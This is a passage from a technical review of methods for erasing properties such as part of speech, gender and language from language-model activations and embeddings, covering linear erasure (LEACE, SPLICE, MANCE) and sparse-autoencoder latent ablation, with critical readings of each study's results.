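If a property is removed at only one layer, later layers can rebuild it. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE to the input of every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They had to fit the edits in order because each one changes the next layer's input. They fitted LEACE to the first layer's input, applied it, ran the layer on the edited activations, and fitted the next edit to the result. Concept scrubbing was impractical with INLP, which deletes so many directions that using it at several layers reduces the output to gibberish.

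Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven text-generating models and measured the prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. In Pythia-6.9B it rose from 0.64 to 3.57, worse than the 2.66 from predicting each token only by how common it is. Deleting equally many random directions at every layer had little or no effect. They conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

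The measured importance of part of speech depends on the removal method. The paper repeats the test with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also achieves zero covariance but ignores correlations between features. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had an error of 3.24 with SAL, compared with 1.73 with LEACE. The paper attributes the gap to SAL's damage to other features and notes that SAL alone would have made parts of speech look more important than they are. LEACE could also overstate their importance, because it weakens anything correlated with the label, and part of speech is correlated with word identity, inflection and position in the sentence. The random control doesn't test for this, because random directions don't match any specific correlated feature.

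At certain layers in some models, LEACE also made the edited activations grow until the computation failed. LEACE's projection is generally not orthogonal, so it can lengthen some vectors, which an orthogonal projection can't do. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by blending LEACE with SAL's orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise have grown.

They would like scrubbing tested on much narrower properties. Part of speech affects nearly every prediction a model makes, so removing it from all layers was likely to damage the model severely. Removing the plural from every layer might do far less harm.

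### Protecting a second property

LEACE minimises the total change to the activations, but the smallest change isn't necessarily the least harmful one. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method called SPLICE that lets the editor name a property to protect. If *z* is the property to remove and *y* the one to protect, the matrix has to satisfy two conditions:

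$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$$

The second condition leaves the covariance between the activations and *y* unchanged. Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least.

In the example, using SPLICE to remove French while protecting accents puts (*w* − 0.8*z*)/0.36 on the accent axis and 0.8 times that value on the language axis. The value on the accent axis is ±0.56 for nine texts out of ten and ±5 for the rest. The covariance with *w* returns to its original value only because SPLICE amplifies what LEACE left. Both methods' outputs contain the same information, but the mean squared change is 4.56 for SPLICE and 1.64 for LEACE.

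Holsteg and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without a weight penalty will make the same predictions whichever output it is trained on. Protection can therefore matter only if the classifier has such a penalty or if whatever follows the edit is not retrained. Editing a trained language model meets the second condition because its later layers stay unchanged.

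One test of SPLICE used toxic and non-toxic user comments in English, German and French. The researchers removed language from a model's final embeddings, then retrained a toxicity classifier with a weight penalty. They varied how strongly toxicity and language were correlated in the training data, but kept the two uncorrelated in the test data. SPLICE's accuracy relative to LEACE and SAL rose as the correlation in the training data increased.

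In another test, the researchers left the output step of three Llama models unchanged. They had the models complete sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured how a profession's gender stereotype and its factual gender (as in *waitress*) affected the odds of *he* over *she*. They tried to remove the stereotype and protect factual gender. In Llama 2 7B, the stereotype originally multiplied the odds by 3.6 per unit of its score, and factual gender multiplied them by 15.7. LEACE changed the stereotype's factor to 0.85 and factual gender's to 12.1, and SPLICE changed them to 0.79 and 24.3.

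SPLICE thus made factual gender count for more than in the original model. Every method also slightly reversed the stereotype, because its factor fell below 1, which lowers the odds of *he*. The accent example has the same pattern. A later layer that used to read *w* from the accent axis receives about 2.8*w* − 2.2*z* after SPLICE, so the protected property gets a larger weight and the removed one a negative weight. In Llama 3 8B, though, SPLICE reduced the factor for factual gender from 19.0 to 13.4, a smaller loss than with LEACE (7.7). This drop doesn't fit the claim by Holsteg and colleagues that SPLICE increased or preserved the factor.

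All these tests edited the last layer. Holsteg and colleagues report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers. Anyone using it also has to know in advance which properties to protect. For an early-layer edit to French, these could include accents, spelling, names and much else.

### Erasing what a nonlinear probe can find

No linear method guarantees that a nonlinear probe can't recover the removed property. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) introduces a method designed to remove the information such probes can use. The method's premise is that activations from ordinary text occupy only a small, structured part of the activation space. An edit that moves activations outside this part may produce vectors the model doesn't normally encounter, and so damage other information.

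MANCE edits each activation separately over many rounds. It first trains a probe, a small neural network that predicts the property. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. Next, it finds the unedited activations closest to the one it is editing and works out in which directions these neighbours vary most. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation. Finally, it subtracts a multiple of the activation's component along the resulting direction, limiting the size of the step based on how far away the neighbours are. For one version of MANCE, this multiple averaged about 29 on language models. Any multiple above 1 reverses the component's sign. MANCE retrains the probe every eight rounds, because a new probe may find information that the old one missed.

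The largest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and another projection that reduces differences between the classes in how activations vary. In the example with accents, French and English have equal averages after LEACE and also vary equally, so only the nonlinear rounds could remove the remaining signal.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method on 119 combinations of model and property. Of these, 80 involved images, and the other 39 used the middle layers of 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the language models, they tried to remove sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of the person in a biography, and whether an answer was safe. For each property, they chose a second one to preserve, such as the person's profession, and set limits on how far a probe's accuracy on it could fall.

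With a limit of one percentage point, a new nonlinear probe beat the most common guess by 19 points on average after LEACE alone. Adding MANCE reduced this advantage to 1.5 points. With a limit of three points, MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 37 of 39 cases, and the new probe's average advantage was close to zero. A version without the restriction to the neighbours' directions left an advantage of nearly 10 points and stayed within the limit in only 30 cases, so the restriction seems to help.

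The comparison with LEACE is somewhat biased towards MANCE. For methods that run in rounds, such as MANCE, the researchers reported the round with the best result within the limit, apparently chosen on the same test data used for scoring. They could not do this for LEACE because it produces only one result.

Gender may also not have been fully removed. MANCE++ brought the gender probe down to chance in 12 of the 13 models, with the loss in profession accuracy limited to five points. But gender and profession are strongly correlated in these biographies, so a classifier that can still identify nurses and surgeons nearly as well as before can beat chance on gender by guessing the more common gender in each profession. The gender probe was a small network trained on 7,200 examples, and it may have failed to detect what a better probe would find. Avitan and colleagues caution that their scores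 are measurements with one type of probe, not guarantees.

The MANCE experiments didn't put the edited activations back into the models to see what text came out. They also didn't test any surface linguistic property, so it is unclear how MANCE would affect spelling or language in an early layer. MANCE is slower than LEACE, taking about eight minutes in the timing test where LEACE took a few seconds.

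### Erasing language from document embeddings

Linear erasure has worked well for comparing whole documents. Search systems often turn each document into a single vector, called an embedding, and find similar documents by looking for nearby vectors. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, wanted embeddings in which a German summary of a court case is close to the French summary of the same case. In many models, language affects a document's position so much that its nearest neighbours are mostly documents in the same language.

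They used ten embedding models to embed parallel German, French and Italian summaries of Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions. For each pair of languages, they pooled the documents, fitted LEACE with language as the label, and applied it to all the embeddings. They then measured how often the document closest to a summary was its counterpart in the other language.

| Embedding model | Languages | Before erasure | After erasure |
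|---|---|---|---|
| E5-base | German and French | 17.8% | 74.8% |
| E5-large | German and Italian | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| E5-large | French and Italian | 83.1% | 98.3% |
| Nomic-v2 | German and French | 59.6% | 76.7% |
| MiniLM | German and French | 0.8% | 3.0% |

The success rate rose for all ten models and all three language pairs. The gain was small for MiniLM, a model intended mainly for English. Erasing language information makes documents easier to compare across languages, but it can't add information about German that the model never learned.

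This task was easier than editing a language model for three reasons. The court publishes its summaries in parallel, so a document's language was almost unrelated to its content. In terms of the earlier example, the correlation between *z* and *w* was close to zero, so LEACE could remove one with little effect on the other. The researchers also compared documents by dot product, which is linear in each embedding, and there were no later layers that could use what remained of the language in a nonlinear form. Finally, language was easy to locate. In the German and French embeddings from one model, the direction of greatest variation separated the two languages almost perfectly. Across the tasks with paired documents, erasure helped more when a single direction accounted for more of the variation (*r* = 0.79).

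Fan and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same documents they used for the search test, so these results don't show how well the edit works on new documents. They did check whether erasure harms embeddings of other texts. They used two erasers, one fitted to congressional bills and newspaper articles and the other to two sources of legal summaries, and applied them to two embedding models. Average scores on standard tests of legal search, news search and sentence similarity didn't fall.

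These checks are reassuring, but both erasers removed a document's source, not its language. With two sources, LEACE deletes only one direction, and that direction may matter little for unrelated texts. Erasing language could do more harm, for example when users want search results in the language of their query. Fan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues that used LEACE to remove language from search embeddings, with mixed results. Fan and colleagues suggest that erasure may help less when matching a short query to a long document, as in that study, than when matching two documents of the same kind.

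## Removing a property through sparse autoencoder features

Linear projection applies the same edit to every activation, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows an edit that depends on the context. If one entry in the SAE's dictionary responded only to French, setting it to zero would change the activations of French text and leave those of English text unchanged. Whether this works in practice depends on how well the dictionary's entries match the properties people want to remove.

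### How to edit through an SAE

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a long list of numbers *z*, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation of the activation:

$$z = \sigma\big(W(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b$$

Training sets the matrices *W* and *D* and the vectors *b* and *c*. The function σ is usually ReLU or a variant, so no entry of *z* is negative. Researchers often call the entries latents, to distinguish them from the features they are supposed to represent. A latent fires when it is above zero. Row *i* of *W* determines when latent *i* fires. Column *i* of *D*, written $d_i$, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction.

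The standard training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the token *Canada* to illustrate why a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should separate features that neurons mix. The activation at *Canada* might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". An SAE can give each feature its own latent because it can have many more latents than the layer has dimensions. Training penalizes the use of many latents at once, so the SAE should represent *Canada* using only the few latents for the features that are present.

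In simple cases, an SAE learns a separate latent for each feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations built from four features that occurred independently, and each latent came to represent exactly one feature.

The reconstruction of a real activation is never perfect, so there is an error ε = *h* − *ĥ*. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat this error as another part of the model and leave it in place. Changing latent *i* from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ then gives

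$$h' = Dz' + b + \varepsilon = h + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

Ablation sets $z_i'$ to zero, which subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the activation. Clamping sets it to a chosen value, often a high one to strengthen the property. Like steering, both add a multiple of a fixed direction, but the multiple depends on the token. Ablation has no effect on tokens where the latent is inactive. Where the latent is active, the edit also changes any other feature whose direction overlaps with $d_i$.

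Discarding the error would change every activation, even if nobody ablated a latent. When Marks and colleagues removed the SAE errors from the residual stream, the models became much worse at a grammar task. Keeping ε avoids this damage, but ε also contains any part of the French representation that the SAE failed to capture, and that part survives the ablation.

### Feature absorption

The best-documented failure of SAEs involves a surface property, the first letter of a word. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then an unfinished one for another word. They compared how well a linear probe and a single SAE latent could recognise that word's first letter from the activation at the word. They chose the latent whose encoder row was closest in direction to the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and had about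 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

No SAE's latents matched the probe. In the sparsest SAEs, the latents rarely fired on words without the property but missed many words that had it. In the least sparse SAEs, the latents fired on most words with the property but also on many without it.

Latent 6510 in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that begin with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. But it didn't fire on *short*, a word the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to *short*, *SHORT* and similar tokens, fired instead. The cosine between its decoder direction and the probe's "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired on *short* about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does when it fires, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

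To check whether the model used the "starts with S" direction in latent 1085, the researchers compared the model's score for the correct letter with its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085, ablating the rest of it had no significant effect. For this word, latent 1085 had replaced the S detector. The researchers call this feature absorption.

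### Why training favours absorption

Absorption occurs because *short* always begins with S, so one feature implies the other. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *w* the direction for the word *short*, both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation is *s* at other S words and *s* + *w* at *short*. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE whose weights depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

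| | Encoder row | Decoder column | Value on other S words | Value on *short* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S latent | *s* − δ*w* | *s* | 1 | 1 − δ |
| *short* latent | *w* | *w* + δ*s* | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction of *short* is (1 − δ)*s* + (*w* + δ*s*) = *s* + *w*, which is exact for every δ. But the latent activations add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the S latent does not activate on *short*.

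The proof lets the second decoder column get longer as δ grows, which understates the penalty. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing the length of every column at 1. The total on *short* then falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, so training still favours absorption.

In this example, at δ = 1, no latent lets an editor remove only the letter from *short*. Ablating the S latent has no effect on *short*, and ablating the *short* latent deletes the word along with the letter. Projecting out the probe's direction would at least affect *short* the same way as other S words.

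Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter a model named for a word. They set the latent for the true first letter to zero and the latent for a random other letter to its usual strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the model often named the new letter. But the edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others, which the averages don't show. Absorption would produce this pattern, although the researchers didn't test whether it was the cause.

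### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues count a word as absorbed if the probe classifies its first letter correctly, the main latents for that letter are all inactive, and ablating one other latent has a much larger effect than ablating any of the rest. That latent must also align at least slightly with the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

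"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and a few trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, varied a lot from letter to letter, and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

These rates are probably underestimates. The measure ignores words for which several latents share the letter, and words on which the main latent fires weakly. Weak firing occurred in artificial data where a specific feature usually but not always came with a general one. The general latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features, compared with 1.00 on inputs with the general feature alone. The measure also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it.

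A related problem, feature splitting, is easier to handle. It occurs when a feature is divided among several latents. One SAE had one latent for words starting with a lowercase *l* and another for words starting with an uppercase *L*, so someone editing the model could ablate both. But the number of latents can grow quickly. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with no latent for punctuation in general.

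### Attempts to prevent absorption

The first-letter task has since become a common test for new SAE designs. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes a training method that disrupts patterns of words that appear together in text, because this co-occurrence leads to absorption. The method reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that some features don't fit along a single direction. In Mistral-7B, the activations for the months form a ring in calendar order, and a latent with one direction can only cover a small arc of it. If only one latent may fire at a time, halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of latents needed. If two latents can fire together, two perpendicular directions would be enough, but they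 prove that an SAE with the standard penalty still lowers its loss by adding more.

Their alternative gives each dictionary unit a small subspace instead of a single direction. It reduced absorption on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, and a single unit contained the whole ring of months, which would make "month" much easier to ablate. In the GPT-2 comparison, however, its reconstructions were worse than a standard SAE's, so more of the activation was in the error term, which ablation does not change.

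Matryoshka SAEs are another remedy. Their first few hundred or thousand latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, so the latents for general features can't leave parts of the reconstruction to more specific ones. But this first group is in effect a very narrow SAE, which introduces a different problem.

### Hedging in narrow SAEs

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE with too few latents for all the features mixes correlated features together, rather than representing some features correctly and ignoring the rest, as it should. In the simplest experiment, the SAE had one latent, and the data had a general feature and a specific one that occurred only with it. The latent learned mostly the general feature, with some of the specific one mixed in.

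The squared error explains this. Let *p* be the probability that the general feature occurs alone and *q* the probability that both occur. For a latent with no bias and the same direction in its encoder and decoder, the error is lowest when that direction is tilted towards the specific feature by an angle θ, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{p}$$

In the experiment, *p* was 0.2 and *q* was 0.05, which gives tan θ ≈ 0.24. The trained latent's cosine with the specific feature was indeed about a quarter of its cosine with the general one. A higher sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often.

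Hedging also occurs when neither feature implies the other. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. A French latent in a narrow SAE might therefore contain some of the "has accented letters" feature and a negative amount of the German feature. Ablating the latent would weaken the accented-letters feature and push the representation of French text slightly towards German.

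Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B by adding 64 latents to each trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones represent, their decoder directions should shift along the new latents' directions. In every SAE, the old directions shifted more along the new ones than along random ones. The shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer but still present with 65,536.

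Wider SAEs have more absorption and narrower ones have more hedging, so changing the width can't remove both problems. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but hedge more. Adjusting how much each group of latents counts in the loss gave a better balance, though both problems remained.

### The wrong sparsity gives the wrong features

The choice of L0 can cause similar mixing, even with enough latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used artificial data with five features, two of them present on average. An SAE with L0 set to 2 recovered all five. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for four of the features each included some of the fifth, which was correlated with them. The researchers had initialized this SAE at the correct solution, so training moved it away from that solution.

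In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with L0 set to 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE built from the true features and restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually prefer the SAE with the better reconstruction at a given sparsity, which here would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. When L0 started too low, raising it to the right value later in training didn't fully repair the damage. The true features of Gemma-2-2B are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated its best L0 from how the decoder's directions relate to one another and to the activations. This estimate agreed with the L0 at which small groups of latents worked best as probes. They conclude that most SAEs in common use are too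 sparse.

### Finding linguistic latents with sentence pairs

Anyone editing a property still has to find its latents. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched for 145 linguistic features, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, in SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The features covered morphology (such as plurals and past tense), syntax, semantics and pragmatics (such as politeness).

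For each feature, they wrote 50 sentences containing it, then removed it from each with as small a change as possible, for example by replacing *is eaten* with *eats* to remove the passive. They scored every latent by how often it switched on when the feature was added and off when the feature was removed. From the ten highest-scoring latents, GPT-4o chose those that seemed to represent the feature.

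On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen English latents scored 0.75 on average for morphology and between 0.78 and 0.82 for the other three groups. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the same sentences used to choose the latents. The pairs also don't always isolate one property. One example changes *I like these books* to *I like these book*, so a latent that responds to correct agreement could be mistaken for a plural latent.

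Jing and colleagues divide the network into four stages, based on which features were most active in 50 English sentences. Layers 0–2 mainly encode morphology and basic syntax, layers 3–8 complex syntax, layers 9–16 discourse and pragmatics, and layers 17–31 deeper meaning and figures of speech.

Their own measurements give only weak support for the first stage. At layer 0, the average peak activation of English morphology latents was 0.03, the lowest of the four groups, compared with 0.12 for syntax and 0.13 for pragmatics. Past tense and plurals may rank high in the first layers partly because they occur in so many sentences. By layer 30, the morphology average had risen to 1.89, which fits Li and Subramani's probing results, where inflection stayed readable throughout the network.

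### What happened when researchers switched the latents off

Jing and colleagues tested whether the latents affect the model's output. They clamped a latent to 10 to strengthen its feature or set it to 0 to weaken it, then used GPT-4o to judge whether the feature had become more or less prominent. For comparison, they did the same with random latents from the same layer. The numbers are the percentage of trials with the intended change.

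| Feature | Layer | Strengthen: chosen latent | Strengthen: random | Weaken: chosen latent | Weaken: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 18 | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 22 | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 26 | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 31 | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

Strengthening a feature worked better than random clamping in every case, but ablation clearly worked only for politeness. Ablating the latent for past tense, the only surface property in the table, succeeded in 48% of trials, compared with 44% for random latents. With 50 trials per condition, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers write that all the features show clear causal effects, which is too strong a claim for the ablation results.

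They suggest that other latents compensate when one is missing. If so, ablating several together should work better than ablating one. They tried this at layer 26, where similes and politeness each had four related latents. The success rate rose as they ablated more of these latents, but it rose equally when they ablated random ones, probably because the text was getting worse in general. The four latents may not be the important ones, or the remaining information may be in other layers or in the SAE's error.

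Ablation also had side effects. In one example, the model described winter less vividly without its simile latent, even though the prompt hadn't asked for a simile.

### Serbian in two scripts

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss, so a researcher can change the script and nothing else. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used this to separate the effects of script, language, wording and meaning on SAE latents.

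Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, ran them through Gemma-3-27B, and recorded which latents fired at the last token. The overlap between two sentences is the number of latents that fire on both, divided by the number that fire on at least one. These are the averages over all 62 layers:

| Sentences compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 |
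| English original and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

Changing the script had the smallest effect. Even when script, language and wording all changed, sentences with the same meaning overlapped three times as much as unrelated sentences, and their overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

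These figures may understate how much script changes the latents elsewhere in the sentence, because most of the sentences presumably end in a full stop, which is the same character in both scripts. Karne also cites a 2026 study by Verma and colleagues in which text written in Latin letters activated a largely different set of latents from text in the language's native script. Karne argues that this differs from the Serbian result because models rarely see such romanised text, whereas both Serbian scripts are in normal use.

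### Why a label may fail in another script

Each layer has thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect. Researchers usually have a language model generate a short label for a latent, such as "Olympic athletes", from the texts on which it fires most strongly. Anyone who ablates the latent based on this label assumes that the label is also accurate for other texts.

Karne tested this on latents that were labeled with a topic and fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. He counted how often each latent failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

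| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Karne selected the latents using English and Russian, which gives those languages an advantage. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fair, and its result can't be due to meaning. At layer 53, the latents missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones. One latent labelled "political leaders" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence but not on the Cyrillic version.

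Karne suggests that latents work best on the forms of text the model saw most in training. Serbian makes up only about 0.2% of web pages, and more of it is in Latin letters than in Cyrillic. He didn't test this explanation directly. He also raises the possibility that a related latent fires in place of the missing one (absorption). Absorption is most common in very sparse SAEs, and his had an L0 of only 10 to 20.

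Ablating such a latent would remove the topic from most English text but leave it in much Serbian text. The study excluded labels for surface properties, so it doesn't show how well a "past tense" label would carry over to Serbian. Such a label seems unlikely to do better than the topic labels, because a latent labelled from English examples may depend on endings such as *-ed*, which Serbian doesn't have in either script.

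### Removing latents that a person judges irrelevant

Ablation works better when the editor chooses many latents by their effect on one task. Marks and colleagues first tried this on verb agreement, using sentences such as *The secretaries near the cars have*. They used a fast approximation of activation patching to estimate how much each latent affected the choice between *has* and *have*. Ablating a few of the most influential latents eliminated the ability of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to choose the right form. Getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

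This result provides little evidence about early layers. The experiment left out the first third of the latents found, because those mostly handled specific words, and the test sentences used different words. It also measured only the choice of verb form, so other uses of the plural may have suffered too.

Their second application, SHIFT, removes an unwanted cue from a classifier. They trained classifiers on top of the two models to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses', but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifiers learned to rely mostly on gender. Linear erasure can't fix this using the same data, because making the average activations for men and women equal would also make those for professors and nurses equal.

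In SHIFT, people supply the missing information. Marks and colleagues found the latents that mattered most to each classifier, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. After looking at the texts on which each latent fired, they judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant to a person's profession, such as latents that promote words associated with women. They ablated these latents, then retrained only the classifier's final step on the original biased data.

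They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" is the classifier's accuracy when its answers are scored as guesses of the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups. All figures are percentages.

| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
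|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

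SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data. The neuron method did much worse, although it used the balanced data to choose which neurons to ablate. The neurons that carried the most gender information were also useful for recognising professions.

Absorption matters less in this setting. If a latent for *she* or *actress* has absorbed part of the gender feature, the editor can still find it by its effect on the classifier, whatever its label. Deleting the latent removes information about the word as well as its gender, but this does little harm because the classifier only has to tell two professions apart.

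A model that writes text needs those words. Its later layers also aren't retrained after an edit, whereas much of SHIFT's success in Gemma came from retraining the final step, which raised accuracy on profession from 76% to 95%. The test measured only whether the classifier relied on gender, so a new probe might still find gender in the edited activations.

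## Input and output language as a test case

Language is a good test of whether researchers can remove a visible property by itself, because they can hold nearly everything else fixed. Parallel collections contain the same sentences in many languages, and software can check which language a model has written in. Language also has separate roles in the network. To answer *Les chats dorment*, the company's assistant has to recognise that the message is in French, represent that some cats are asleep, and choose a language for its reply, which is the only part the company wants to change.

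Even unedited models often answer in the wrong language. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes models that default to English, switch languages unexpectedly, or ignore an instruction to answer in a given language. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) raises the further difficulty that "language" may emerge from features that related languages share because of their scripts, history and training data, rather than being one separable variable.

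### Finding features for a single language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for SAE latents that respond to one language. They ran the same 100 sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They defined the monolinguality of latent *s* for language *L* as

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{L' \neq L} \mu_s^{L'}$$

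where μ is the latent's average activation on a language. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 13788 averages 16.5 on Chinese, 4.7 on Japanese, 2.5 on Korean and at most 2 on the other seven languages. Its score for Chinese is therefore about 15.4. For most languages, one latent scored far higher than all the others.

The score averages over nine languages, so it drops only slightly when a latent also responds to one closely related language. A latent that averaged 50 on French, 40 on Spanish and zero elsewhere would score 45.6 for French and 34.4 for Spanish, so it could rank near the top for both.

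These latents also respond to context. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentences that ended in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. A French noun activated the Spanish latent more and the French latent less when it followed Spanish text than when it appeared alone. Both changes were larger in deeper layers, which fits the earlier finding that the first layers mostly reflect the last few tokens.

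### What ablation did to other languages

Deng and colleagues ablated a language by projecting the decoder directions of its two highest-scoring latents in one layer out of the residual stream. This can change the activations at every token, unlike setting a latent to zero.

Prediction error still rose much more on text in the target language than on other text, as it did when Gurnee and colleagues switched off a French neuron in Pythia. The size of the increase varied widely between layers. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, ablating both French latents together raised the error on French text by more than the two separate ablations combined, which would be expected if each latent can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

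Ablating the French latents hardly changed the error on Japanese text but raised the error on Spanish text considerably in some layers. In six layers between 7 and 15, the second French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish, so removing that part of French in those layers would also affect Spanish.

Deng and colleagues also tested a context-dependent edit, which adds a steering vector only at tokens where the top latents for the old language are active. An ordinary steering vector pushes every token towards the new language, even in text that was never in the old one. To make models continue a text in a different language, they applied the context-dependent edit to three consecutive layers and compared it with ordinary steering in one layer. The context-dependent edit succeeded more often in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and language, and caused less error on other languages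 in 25. The difference in layers probably didn't favour it, since ordinary steering got worse with more layers in a related test.

The ablation results do not show what the models lost. A model's error on French text could rise because it no longer understands the text, or because it understands the text but no longer predicts French words.

### Losing the ability to write French but not to read it

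*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) examines production, comprehension and translation separately in Gemma 3. Ablating a single French-specific latent suppressed the model's French output but didn't impair its comprehension of French or its performance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper concludes that understanding French and tending to write it depend on separate mechanisms.

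The MMLU result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because MMLU is in English and an edit that acts only on French should hardly affect it. The model's intact comprehension is more informative, because usable information about the input language must have survived the edit, possibly in earlier layers, in other latents, or in the SAE's reconstruction error.

The paper calls such edits shallow because they bias a model's output without changing its stored knowledge. It suggests that edits to neurons, and possibly even fine-tuning, may work the same way. A shallow edit suits the company, since its assistant must still process French input. It would not be enough if the knowledge itself had to be removed, because a different prompt or some retraining might restore the French output.

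### Swapping one vector between two translations

If a model can lose the ability to write French while still reading it, the choice of output language may form in a different part of the network from the one that processes input. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for where this choice forms in the base version of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers and no training as an assistant.

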